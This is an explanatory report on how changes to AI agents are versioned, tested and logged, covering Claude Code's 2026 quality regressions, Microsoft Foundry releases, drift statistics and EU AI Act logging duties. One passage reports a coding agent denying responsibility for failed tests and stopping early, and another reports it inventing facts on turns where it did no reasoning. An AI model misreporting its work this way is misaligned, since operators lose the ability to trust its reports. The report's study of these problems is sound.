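The reasoning fault passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of how messages queue. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code with the surrounding code available, Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6 did not.

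Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and found no measurable decline. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. A test of a few hundred tasks can easily miss a difference that small.

Complaints from users were hard to interpret because the changes reached different people at different times. A developer who kept the default effort might have noticed a decline in early March. A colleague who had chosen high effort would have noticed nothing until 26 March, and from then on only when returning after a long break. Somebody who switched to Opus 4.7 on its release day got the length limit at the same time, and had no earlier experience of the model to compare it with. Together, their complaints would suggest a tool that got vaguely worse over nearly seven weeks. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports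 from ordinary variation in feedback.

Fortune (2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, along with an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that the changelog had listed the effort change. The statement was correct, but by then Anthropic had also introduced and fixed the reasoning fault, and the changelog mentioned neither change. Fortune later reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

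### The log analysis behind issue 42796

The most detailed evidence from a customer came in early April, when Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD filed issue 42796 on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. In the title, she blamed the "Feb updates" for making Claude Code unusable for complex engineering. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a retrospective by a Claude Code user, credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik.

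The full text is available as benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning from 30 January to 1 April. The logs appear to be mainly Vanik's own, from four programming projects. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write the report, but many of its measures are simple counts that anyone with the logs could repeat.

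| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can break code it hasn't seen, so these figures are a plausible sign of worse work. They are also useful because they come from tool calls, which stay in the log even when the reasoning is hidden.

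The early period is a small baseline, however. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of the total, which implies only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the March period. Vanik also ran more simultaneous sessions in March, between five and more than ten compared with one to three in February, and across more projects.

A change in the mix of work can lower the ratio of files read to edits even if the agent behaves as before on each kind of task. For example, an agent might read 10 files per edit in unfamiliar code and 1.5 in routine fixes. If 60% of its edits are in unfamiliar code, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 6.6. If that share falls to 6%, the average is about 2.0. A shift that large seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, but a smaller one could explain part of it. Comparing sessions on the same project and the same kind of task would help to separate a change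 in the work from a change in the agent.

Some of the report's more dramatic figures are less reliable. It says that requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March while the number of user prompts hardly changed. But it also counts 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally leads to at least one request, so the February request count is probably incomplete. The estimated rise in monthly cost from $345 to $42,121 has the same problem.

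Vanik also wrote a script that blocked the agent from stopping early or denying responsibility for a failed test. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. He added each trigger phrase in response to a particular incident, so the absence of earlier firings may partly reflect when he started looking.

### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

In early March the readable reasoning disappeared from Vanik's logs. The share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March, and was 100% from 12 March. Each reasoning block still had a field called a signature. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the signature contains the model's reasoning in encrypted form and that only Anthropic has the key.

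Encryption hides the reasoning text, but its length can still be estimated because a longer text produces a longer signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both the text and the signature, the correlation between their lengths was 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Vanik's figures imply that he divided the signature's length by about 2.65, so a 1,560-character signature gives an estimate of 589 characters of reasoning.

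By this method, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in the baseline to 720 in late February, a drop of 67%. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after the text disappeared.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check that the same ratio held once the text was hidden. The readable text may also have been a summary, since McCanna reports that the API returns summaries instead of the full reasoning. The estimates would then measure the length of the summaries, but the percentage changes would still be informative if that length stayed roughly proportional to the reasoning.

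Vanik's data give little support to his further claim that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning according to demand. After 8 March, the longest hourly median signature was 8.8 times as long as the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the hour with the longest median had only 13 blocks, and the hour with the next longest had 50. Without those two hours, the later ratio is also about 2.6.

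### Comparing the logs with Anthropic's dates

The weekly figures make it possible to test each of Anthropic's changes against the fall in reading.

| Week beginning | File reads per edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 launched, with "adaptive thinking" as the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | default effort lowered; reasoning text starts to disappear |
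| 9 March | 2.2 | reasoning text fully hidden |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | reasoning fault begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | reasoning fault continues; logs end on 1 April |

About three-quarters of the ratio's fall from 6.6 to 2.0 happened before any of the three changes. The ratio was already 3.2 in the last week of February.

The lower default effort could have contributed to the smaller decline in March, but the estimated length of reasoning hardly changed after the default changed. This may be because Vanik was, by his account, already running at maximum effort, so a new default would not have affected him. He may not have run at that level all month, because the changelog shows that a release on 10 March removed the "max" level, which was available again by early April.

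The reasoning fault overlaps only the last week of the logs. Interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between 24 March and 1 April, which would fit the agent becoming more forgetful, but the ratio of reads to edits shows no clear break. The length limit came two weeks after the logs ended, so it can't have affected them.

Anthropic replied to the issue before it published its own account. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that hiding the text changed the display and did not reduce the reasoning. He pointed to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn, to explain the February decline. He advised users who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting. According to Agent Hypervisor, he closed the issue as completed.

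Vanik answered that he had also turned adaptive thinking off. If he had done so from the start, Cherny's explanation doesn't apply to his sessions. The February decline may also have come from Opus 4.6 itself, which arrived in the middle of Vanik's baseline period. A new model can read differently from its predecessor, and the published figures don't separate sessions by model. The decline therefore has at least three possible causes: the new model, its way of allocating reasoning, and Vanik's changing workload.

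A few hours later, Cherny found a problem that Anthropic's eventual list did not include. He read five transcripts from another user, all at high effort. He reported in a follow-up comment that the model had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning. The user turned adaptive thinking off but soon reported more bad results.

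Anthropic didn't mention this finding in its account of 23 April. Agent Hypervisor suggests that the reasoning fault may have been responsible, but that fault deleted earlier reasoning and would not by itself stop the model from writing more. Anthropic may have found another explanation or dropped the idea, and customers can't tell which from what it published.

A different set of logs showed a change much more clearly. Agent Hypervisor describes Sean Swanson's analysis of 119,866 API calls, each with a record of how long Anthropic would keep the cached prompt. From 1 February to 5 March, the lifetime was always one hour. From 8 March, it was five minutes for 83% to 93% of what Claude Code wrote to the cache. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company made the change deliberately. Agent Hypervisor later attributed the cache problems to the reasoning fault instead, but that fault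 began almost three weeks after the lifetimes changed.

Swanson could date the change to within three days because the log contained the setting itself. Vanik had to infer changes from the agent's behaviour, which also depends on the model and the work. His logs are good evidence that something changed in his use of Claude Code, but poor evidence of how many other customers had the same experience.

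### What a customer's version record would have needed

Recording the model's name would not have revealed any of the three changes. Recording Claude Code's version number would have helped, but Anthropic's changelog lists 38 releases between 4 March and 18 April, nearly one a day, and most changed things like menus and error messages. A customer who saw worse results after an update would have had many possible causes to check, and two of the three actual causes were missing from the changelog.

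To identify the changes directly, the customer would have needed to store what Claude Code sent to the model.

| Change | What to record |
|---|---|
| Lower default effort | the effort value in each request, and whether the user or the default set it |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | any instruction to clear reasoning, including those in request headers, and the number of tokens read from the cache |
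| Length limit | the full system prompt, or a hash of it, with a stored copy of each new text |

These records would have shown the reasoning fault as an instruction repeated in every request after a break, when it should have appeared only once. Even without a record of the instruction, a run of cache misses in resumed sessions would have been a reason to investigate.

The release of 16 April added a setting that exports full API requests and responses as OpenTelemetry records. The length limit arrived the same day, so a customer who turned the setting on immediately would have captured the new instruction but had no earlier prompt to compare it with. Before then, customers could have captured such records by putting their own recorder between Claude Code and the API, as Vanik did to check that responses no longer contained readable reasoning.

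They also have to keep the records for long enough. The changelog refers to the deletion of conversations older than 30 days. A customer who kept sessions for only that period and read Anthropic's explanation on 23 April would have had none from before about 24 March, and so none from before the effort change. Vanik had lost his January logs and recommends keeping sessions for a year. That makes comparisons possible but requires storing a year of source code and conversations, so a company may prefer to keep the settings and counts for longer than the text.

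An operator can tell from stored settings that the harness changed, but not whether the change made the agent worse. To find that out, the operator needs to run the same tasks on both versions, which is easier with a complete description of each.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers. It also promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, measure the effect of individual lines, and improve the tool it uses to review code. It would give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial, broader tests and a gradual release. It set up an account on X to explain product decisions and said it would post the same updates on GitHub.

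These measures should catch more problems before release, but they don't include a promise to publish every change to the system prompt. Gradual releases also make a customer's records harder to interpret, because two people running the same version may have different settings. Related faults continued to appear, and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) counted eight fixes in one September release for problems that discarded cached prompts or reasoning.

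## Microsoft Foundry: releasing and comparing versions of an agent workflow

Claude Code's customers received Anthropic's changes without choosing them. A company that builds its own agent can test a new version before any customer uses it, but must then make sure customers get the version it tested. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, an October 2026 guide, explains how to do this in Foundry, the Microsoft service that runs the shop's refund agent. Microsoft says the advice comes from several systems already in production.

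A workflow version is a fixed combination of model, harness and process steps that a company deploys together. Foundry numbers the versions of each agent. According to Microsoft's *Get agent version*, nobody can edit an existing version, and every update creates a new one under the same name.

### A release, step by step

Suppose version 7 of the refund agent is serving customers and the support team has rewritten its instructions. The shop would release version 8 like this:

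1. Fix the serving version. The shop tells Foundry to send all customers to version 7.
2. Create the candidate. The shop creates version 8, writes down the number that Foundry assigns and waits for the status "active".
3. Test that exact version. Every test asks for version 8 by number.
4. Approve it. A person reads the results and approves version 8, again by number.
5. Promote it. The shop tells Foundry to send customers to version 8.
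6. Watch it. Staff compare refunds, errors and complaints with those from before the change.
7. Roll back if necessary. The shop sends customers to version 7 again.

The first step has to come before the second because Foundry sends requests to the latest version by default, so version 8 would otherwise go live as soon as somebody created it. Microsoft reports that teams easily overlooked the need to keep customers away from untested versions.

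Using the version number also prevents tests from mixing results from different versions. If the tests use the "latest" version and a colleague creates version 9 halfway through, some results will come from version 8 and the rest from version 9. Developers can also mark a candidate as a draft, which, according to Microsoft, keeps it out of "latest" and stops Foundry from promoting it automatically. This setting is off by default.

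Microsoft's *Deploy hosted agent* tells developers to wait for the "active" status before sending requests, but that status doesn't guarantee the agent works. Microsoft's *hosted agents*, a page of posts about Foundry, includes a report from a customer whose new version became active and then failed on its first request. The logs showed that Foundry's machine could not finish installing a package. The same program ran correctly on the customer's own computer, and the same deployment method had worked about two weeks earlier.

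A version can also run without errors but contain the wrong code. *The deployment succeeded but I deployed the wrong agent* (2026) describes a Foundry deployment from the wrong revision. It recommends a check that stops the deployment unless the code matches the approved commit, a saved snapshot of the code with its own identifier. Checking against a commit's identifier is safer than checking against a branch name, because a branch changes whenever developers add to it.

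A company that runs its agent in several regions has to check each one, since the available models, tools and settings may differ between regions. Foundry numbers versions separately in each project, so version 8 in the test project could be version 5 in the live one. AgentOps, a release tool for Foundry, therefore records the prompt's hash and the code's commit with every version. Microsoft advises developers to compare these instead of the version numbers.

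Rolling back affects only future requests. It doesn't recover money that version 8 has already paid out, or remove anything it wrote to customers' records.

Other suppliers offer similar controls. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, anyone with a workspace key can change an agent's instructions, and there is no built-in approval step. Software that doesn't specify a version gets the new instructions in its next session. Anthropic suggests that production software always specify a version number, and that customers put any change to that number through their normal review. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes an editable "live" version alongside fixed, numbered ones, and recommends saving a fixed version before using an agent in production.

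### What a version record has to pin

To repeat a test or explain an old refund, the shop needs a record of everything that could have affected the agent's decision. Much of that can change without the shop doing anything.

| Part | What to record | How it can change without the operator acting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | supplier and dated snapshot | the supplier points a general name at a newer snapshot, or changes the servers that run it |
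| System prompt | full text and a hash | the supplier edits instructions in a harness it controls |
| Tool definitions | names, descriptions, parameters and version | an outside company changes a tool that it hosts |
| Settings | reasoning effort, token limits and other values, including defaults | the supplier changes a default |
| Memory and retrieved data | a dated copy or hash of the documents, and the contents of memory | conversations add to the memory, or an outside page changes |
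| Process steps | code commit, order of steps, and versions of libraries and other agents | the platform updates software that the code depends on |
| Permissions | roles, spending limits and credentials | a credential expires, or an outside service changes its access rules |

Changes on the supplier's side can still affect a dated snapshot. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that Anthropic documented in September 2025. They affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the interface customers used, and one misrouted up to 16% of requests.

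Foundry's version number doesn't cover everything in the table either. In Microsoft's sample code, a version identifies its model by the name of a deployment, which the operator sets up separately. If somebody points that deployment at a different model, the agent's version number can stay the same.

Shared tools cause a similar problem. Several Foundry agents can use one "toolbox", a set of tools with its own version numbers. When an administrator promotes a new toolbox version, every agent that uses the default gets it at once. This lets administrators repair a faulty tool quickly, but it also means that an agent's tools can change after it has passed its tests. One of the posts on Microsoft's page warns that evaluation results expire, and tells developers to run the tests again on the deployed version.

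An operator's own staff can also make changes that nobody records. Microsoft's guide recommends deciding who is responsible for each setting, because release software, security software and people using the web portal can all change settings.

### A record of two versions

A registry entry might contain only the version's label. The shop's full record could look like this, with the serving version and the candidate side by side.

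| Part | Version 7 (serving) | Version 8 (candidate) |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | `4c1e07` | `4c1e07` |
| Model | snapshot of 14 May 2026 | same |
| System prompt | hash `b81f`: "Follow the refund policy." | hash `e27a`: adds "Pass claims made after the deadline to a supervisor." |
| Tools | toolbox version 3: order look-up, policy search, payment | same |
| Settings | medium effort, at most 4,000 tokens per response | same |
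| Retrieved data | policy folder as of 1 July, including the old 60-day page | policy folder as of 9 July, without the old page |
| Memory | none between conversations | same |
| Process steps | look up order, read policy, decide, act, reply | same |
| Permissions | read orders and policy; pay up to $100 without a supervisor | same |
| Tests | 400 cases, run twice | 400 cases, run once |
| Approval | Tom, 1 July | waiting for Tom |

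The comparison shows that version 8 has both a new prompt and a new policy folder. If it handles late claims better in the planned test, the shop won't know which change caused the improvement. The shop could find out by also testing the new prompt with the old folder and the old prompt with the new folder.

The folder is a problem for the live agent too. If versions 7 and 8 read the same folder, deleting the old page changes what version 7 does, although its version number stays the same. Rolling back from version 8 to version 7 would not restore the page. To rerun the $240 coffee machine refund under the original conditions, the shop needs the copy from 1 July.

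If a language model scores the test results, the record should also include that model's version. Foundry lets developers choose the scoring model separately from the one the agent uses. If the scoring model changes between the two tests, it may cause a difference in scores even if the agent performs the same.

### Measuring drift between versions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define the drift between two consecutive versions as the probability that they choose different outcomes for the same request:

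D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)),

where x is a request drawn at random from those the agent receives, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses. For the refund agent, the possible outcomes might be to pay, refuse, ask for more information or pass the claim to a supervisor. The shop can estimate D as the share of its test cases in which the outcome changes.

Suppose the shop runs 400 cases on both versions, and the outcome differs in 28. The estimate of D is 28/400, or 7%. But a language model can make different choices on the same request, so the shop also runs version 7 a second time. The outcome differs from the first run in 20 cases, or 5%. Most of the 7% could therefore be ordinary variation, and the new version might explain the remaining two percentage points.

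That gap is within sampling error. Another 400 cases would give slightly different percentages, and the standard error shows how much the gap would typically vary. If the two comparisons were independent, it would be

√(0.07 × 0.93/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, about 3.3 points, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1.3 to 5.3 points. Zero is inside that range, so the test is not good evidence that version 8 behaves differently overall. It is also poor evidence that the versions behave alike, since a gap of five points would mean about 500 extra changed outcomes in every 10,000 requests.

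The two comparisons are not independent, because they use the same cases and the same first run of version 7. A more exact test leaves out the cases that changed in both. If there were 10 of those, 18 cases changed only under version 8 and 10 changed only when version 7 ran again. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so the conclusion is the same. A larger overlap could change the conclusion, so the shop should keep the outcome of every case as well as the totals.

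More cases would narrow the margin. By the simpler formula, the shop would need about 1,100 cases for a two-point gap to exceed the margin, and about 2,200 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The coffee machine run took 7.5 seconds. At that speed, running 2,200 cases three times each, one after another, would take almost 14 hours.

### What the drift figure can miss

An overall figure can hide a large change in one kind of case. Suppose the new instructions are about claims made after the deadline, and 40 of the 400 test cases are claims of this kind.

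| Cases | Number | Changed from version 7 to 8 | Changed when version 7 ran twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late claims | 40 | 12 (30%) | 2 (5%) |
| All other claims | 360 | 16 (4.4%) | 18 (5%) |
| Total | 400 | 28 (7%) | 20 (5%) |

The gap for late claims is 25 points, about three times its standard error, so version 8 very probably handles them differently. The other claims changed no more than usual. The shop should choose which groups to compare before it sees the results, because anyone who checks enough groups will eventually find a large gap by chance.

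D also counts corrections and new mistakes in the same way. Suppose 17 of the 28 changes correct an error, 8 introduce one, and 3 replace one wrong outcome with another. The number of correct outcomes rises by 9, which raises accuracy by 2.25 points. A shop that looked only at accuracy would not notice the 8 claims that version 7 handled correctly and the new version got wrong. Running those 8 again would show which of the new errors persist. Abbas and colleagues recommend using D to find the requests that need inspection, and do not treat a high value as a failure in itself.

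They also acknowledge that D cannot detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome is the same. If version 7 pays a customer $240 and version 8 pays $24, D counts the case as unchanged because both outcomes are "pay". It also counts a case as unchanged if both versions wrongly pay for the coffee machine. The shop therefore needs to check amounts and correctness separately.

Rare mistakes may not appear in the test. If one request in 1,000 triggers a particular mistake, a random set of 400 test cases has about a 67% chance of including none that trigger it.

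Microsoft pointed out in November 2026 that an agent can also lose accuracy without any change to its code, when customers make new kinds of request that expose gaps in what it can do. Comparing versions on an old set of cases won't reveal this. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a fixed set, to allow comparison over time, and a fresh set.

### Testing a supplier's update before adopting it

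Chishti and colleagues want a company to treat a new model like any other software update and adopt it only after it passes the company's own tests. The company first writes down what the model must do. It then groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause and sets a pass mark for each group. If any group falls below its mark, the company reviews the update before using it. In their example of a coding assistant, complex database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured data must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check.

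They tested the idea with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and user login was reliable across models, but results varied more on tasks that required structured data. For example, some models returned an empty result, and one wrote in the wrong programming language. An average over all 25 prompts could have hidden this difference.

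The trial was small, and the researchers generated the responses by hand. They used Claude's website, which doesn't let users pin an exact version. They report that one function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suggest that Anthropic may have changed something in between, but chance could also explain the difference. If a model fails a check in 10% of runs, it will pass five times in a row 59% of the time, and a failure the next day wouldn't be surprising.

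Random failures also make strict pass marks hard to use. Suppose a group has 50 checks and an acceptable model fails each one 1% of the time. A rule that requires all 50 to pass would reject that model in about 39% of tests. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to set the marks and how many runs are enough.

### Suspending an agent until it passes again

*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter system for banks and other financial companies. The system would block any agent not marked "validated" in the company's inventory of agents, even if somebody had deployed it. Each agent's file would list its model and version, its tools, a hash of its system prompt and the other agents it depends on.

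The status could change automatically if the agent's reasoning drifts too far from an approved baseline, an agent it depends on fails validation, or its supplier changes the underlying model. To detect a model change, the system would regularly query the supplier's interface for the version it is running. It would miss any change that the supplier doesn't report there.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the design in a simulation with 17 agents. When one important agent failed, the system blocked the 6 agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other 10 running. The test confirms that the program follows its own rule, but not that the rule would work well in a bank. False alarms could be harmful if they stopped agents that customers rely on. In the simulation, one common way of setting the drift alarm flagged about 90% of the most important agents when nothing was wrong,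 so the researchers replaced it with a method that avoided this.

The alarm also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which the company may not receive in full and which can look normal while the agent's behaviour changes.

These ideas have had very different amounts of testing. Microsoft bases its release procedure on systems in production. Chishti and colleagues tried theirs on real models, but not in a working product. The suspension system has run only in simulation, and Abbas and colleagues present the drift statistic in a conceptual paper without experiments. Akuity, which sells release software, describes a working demonstration in *How to Deliver AI Agents with NVIDIA OpenShell and Kargo*. The demonstration releases an agent's code, configuration and permissions together, checks the permissions before deployment, and tests the running agent before each promotion.

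### The cost of pinning

The more an operator pins, the more often it has to test and approve changes. Akuity cites a 2025 survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, in which 70% of respondents updated their prompts at least monthly and more than half updated their models that often. Few of them could justify thousands of test runs for every new sentence in a prompt. A shorter test for minor edits would save money, but it is hard to tell in advance which edits are minor. For example, the instruction that worsened Claude Code's results looked like a small change to its writing style.

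An operator that pins a model also waits longer for improvements, including any that make the model harder to attack. Freezing retrieved data is usually a mistake. The refund agent should read the current policy, so the shop should let the policy change and record which copy the agent read in each run.

According to Microsoft's *Manage hosted agents*, Foundry provides computing power for a hosted agent when a request arrives and withdraws it after 15 minutes without another. Keeping an unused old version available for a rollback should therefore need little computing power.

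But a pinned version works only while the supplier supports everything in it. Suppliers retire old models, and an agent version that names a retired model can't run, so developers can't roll back to it. The platform can also change. Microsoft's *Migrate hosted agents to the refreshed public preview* told customers who had deployed hosted agents before April 2026 that the system running them would be supported only until 22 May. Microsoft did not move the agents automatically, so customers had to redeploy them. Microsoft's *Create agent version from manifest* said that Microsoft would retire Foundry's "workflows" feature on 1 December 2026 and directed developers to another product.

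An operator that runs an openly available model on its own machines can keep that model as long as it likes, but it has to maintain the machines. For most others, pinning delays a change of model and gives them time to test the replacement. Before the old model is retired, the shop should run its test cases on it once more and save the results. It will need them to judge the new model, and it will no longer be able to rerun a case if a customer later disputes a refund that the old version made.

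## The EU AI Act: legal duties to keep logs

Most companies decide for themselves which records of their agents to keep. The European Union's AI Act will make some logs compulsory, but only for "high-risk" systems and not before December 2027. The Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

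### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

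Classification therefore depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, and an agent isn't high-risk just because it can act. The provider sets that purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the draft guidelines, which are not binding, a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes those uses. For example, a supplier that advertises its general office agent as able to rank CVs could not avoid the rules by forbidding that use in its terms.

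### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the three articles on logs (12, 19 and 26).

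Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts using a high-risk agent in November 2027 has no logging duties under the Act as long as the design stays the same. But few agents stay the same for long, partly because suppliers retire the models they use. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new model or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change. A dated version history would be the company's best evidence of what it changed and when.

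### What the logs must cover and who keeps them

The text of the Act in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system might present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose
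- the provider's monitoring of the system after release
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

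Article 12 concerns what a system can record, and two other articles cover how long companies must keep the records. *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for logs that deployers control, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

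None of these articles requires a company to compare its log with a second one, so a gap like the one in Copilot's audit log could go unnoticed, even if it meant the system no longer met Article 12.

### An agent that screens job applicants

The shop might use an agent to read job applications, score them and send the ten best to a recruiter. Such systems are high-risk in the examples given in the European Commission's *Employment*, even if recruiters can overrule the ranking, because the scores are a main input to the decision. An agent that only schedules interviews would be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but its provider would still have to document why it is exempt and register it in an EU database.

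If the shop buys the screening agent, the supplier is the provider and must build in the logging. Each keeps the logs stored on its own systems. If the shop builds the agent itself, it has both sets of duties.

The company that supplies the underlying language model is not automatically the agent's provider. If that company holds the model's reasoning in a form the shop can't read, Articles 19 and 26 don't require anyone to keep a readable copy. But the Act requires the agent's provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to get dated model versions and notice of changes. It has a weaker case for demanding the full reasoning, which Article 12 doesn't mention.

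The table compares the records for this agent, bought from a supplier, with those for the agent that refunded the coffee machine.

| Record | Screening agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of relevant events | required; supplier and shop each keep what they control | useful |
| Full text of applications and messages | not named, but some events may be hard to interpret without it | useful |
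| Written reasoning | not named; useful | useful |
| Version history | required in the supplier's technical documents | useful |
| Entry in a register | the supplier registers the system in the EU database | useful |

Annex IV requires the provider to record the system's version, its relation to earlier versions and any relevant changes in its technical documents, which Article 18 requires it to keep for ten years. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require each log entry to name the version that was running. The supplier could fully describe versions 7 and 8 and the shop could still be unable to tell which one rejected a particular applicant, so the shop should ask for the version number in every entry.

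The agent's written reasoning could help the shop answer an applicant who asks why the agent ranked them low. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The shop should not just copy the agent's reasoning into its reply, because that reasoning can leave out what determined the score.

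As a deployer, the shop must also monitor the agent and tell applicants that it uses one. If the shop has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend the agent and inform the supplier and the authorities. This will be difficult if the supplier holds all the logs and the shop has no right to see them.

### The refund agent

The logging duties don't apply to the refund agent, because deciding whether to refund a coffee machine is not one of the purposes in Annex III and the agent is not a safety component. The "essential services" in the Annex are things like public benefits, credit and health insurance. The shop may still need payment records for tax or accounting, but the AI Act doesn't require it to keep a trace of the $240 refund.

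The agent could come under the rules if its purpose changed. It would probably become high-risk if the shop used it to assess customers' creditworthiness before offering payment by instalments, or to rank job applications. The shop would then take on a provider's duties, even if another company had built the agent. That company would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

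The shop could notice such a change by comparing the agent's traces with the purpose in its registry entry.

### Where the Act is silent on agents

Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention agents, tool calls, prompts, memory or written reasoning. They also don't explain how to link the logs of agents that share a task. The 2026 amendments name "Agentic AI" once, in a list of technologies that outside assessment bodies refer to when they apply for official status, and that entry creates no duty to keep logs.

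Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a combination of agents is classified as high-risk if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read the applications, another score them and a third write the shortlist. However, the articles on logs don't require the three agents to share a trace identifier.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved an agent's shortlist at 4.10 p.m., but not whether the recruiter had opened any of the applications.

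This is a good argument for recording more about oversight, but it is less convincing as an account of what the law requires. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act explicitly requires logs to identify the people who check results, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend the same minimum for every high-risk system. But a provider may be unable to monitor risks in hiring without some record of what recruiters do, and Article 12 covers events relevant to that monitoring. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying these articles, which could settle the question.

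### Unfinished technical standards

Technical standards should make the duties more specific. If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, is a European standard more closely tied to the Act. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German engineering association VDE, the European draft's topics include how to implement logging, how to choose events through risk management, which events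 deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further help.

Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, but that neither standard was finished. iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, from an earlier stage, gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition. If it is published then, companies will have less than six months before the first deadline.

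Even finished standards may leave many logging decisions to each company, so two providers of similar screening agents could reasonably produce different logs. Both drafts connect logging to risk management, so a provider that overlooks a risk may also fail to log the events that would reveal it.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A screening agent's logs contain personal data, including applicants' employment histories and possibly details of their health. The 2026 regulation confirms that EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process because of the AI Act. The main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have a specific purpose for personal data, collect only what is needed for that purpose and keep it no longer than necessary.

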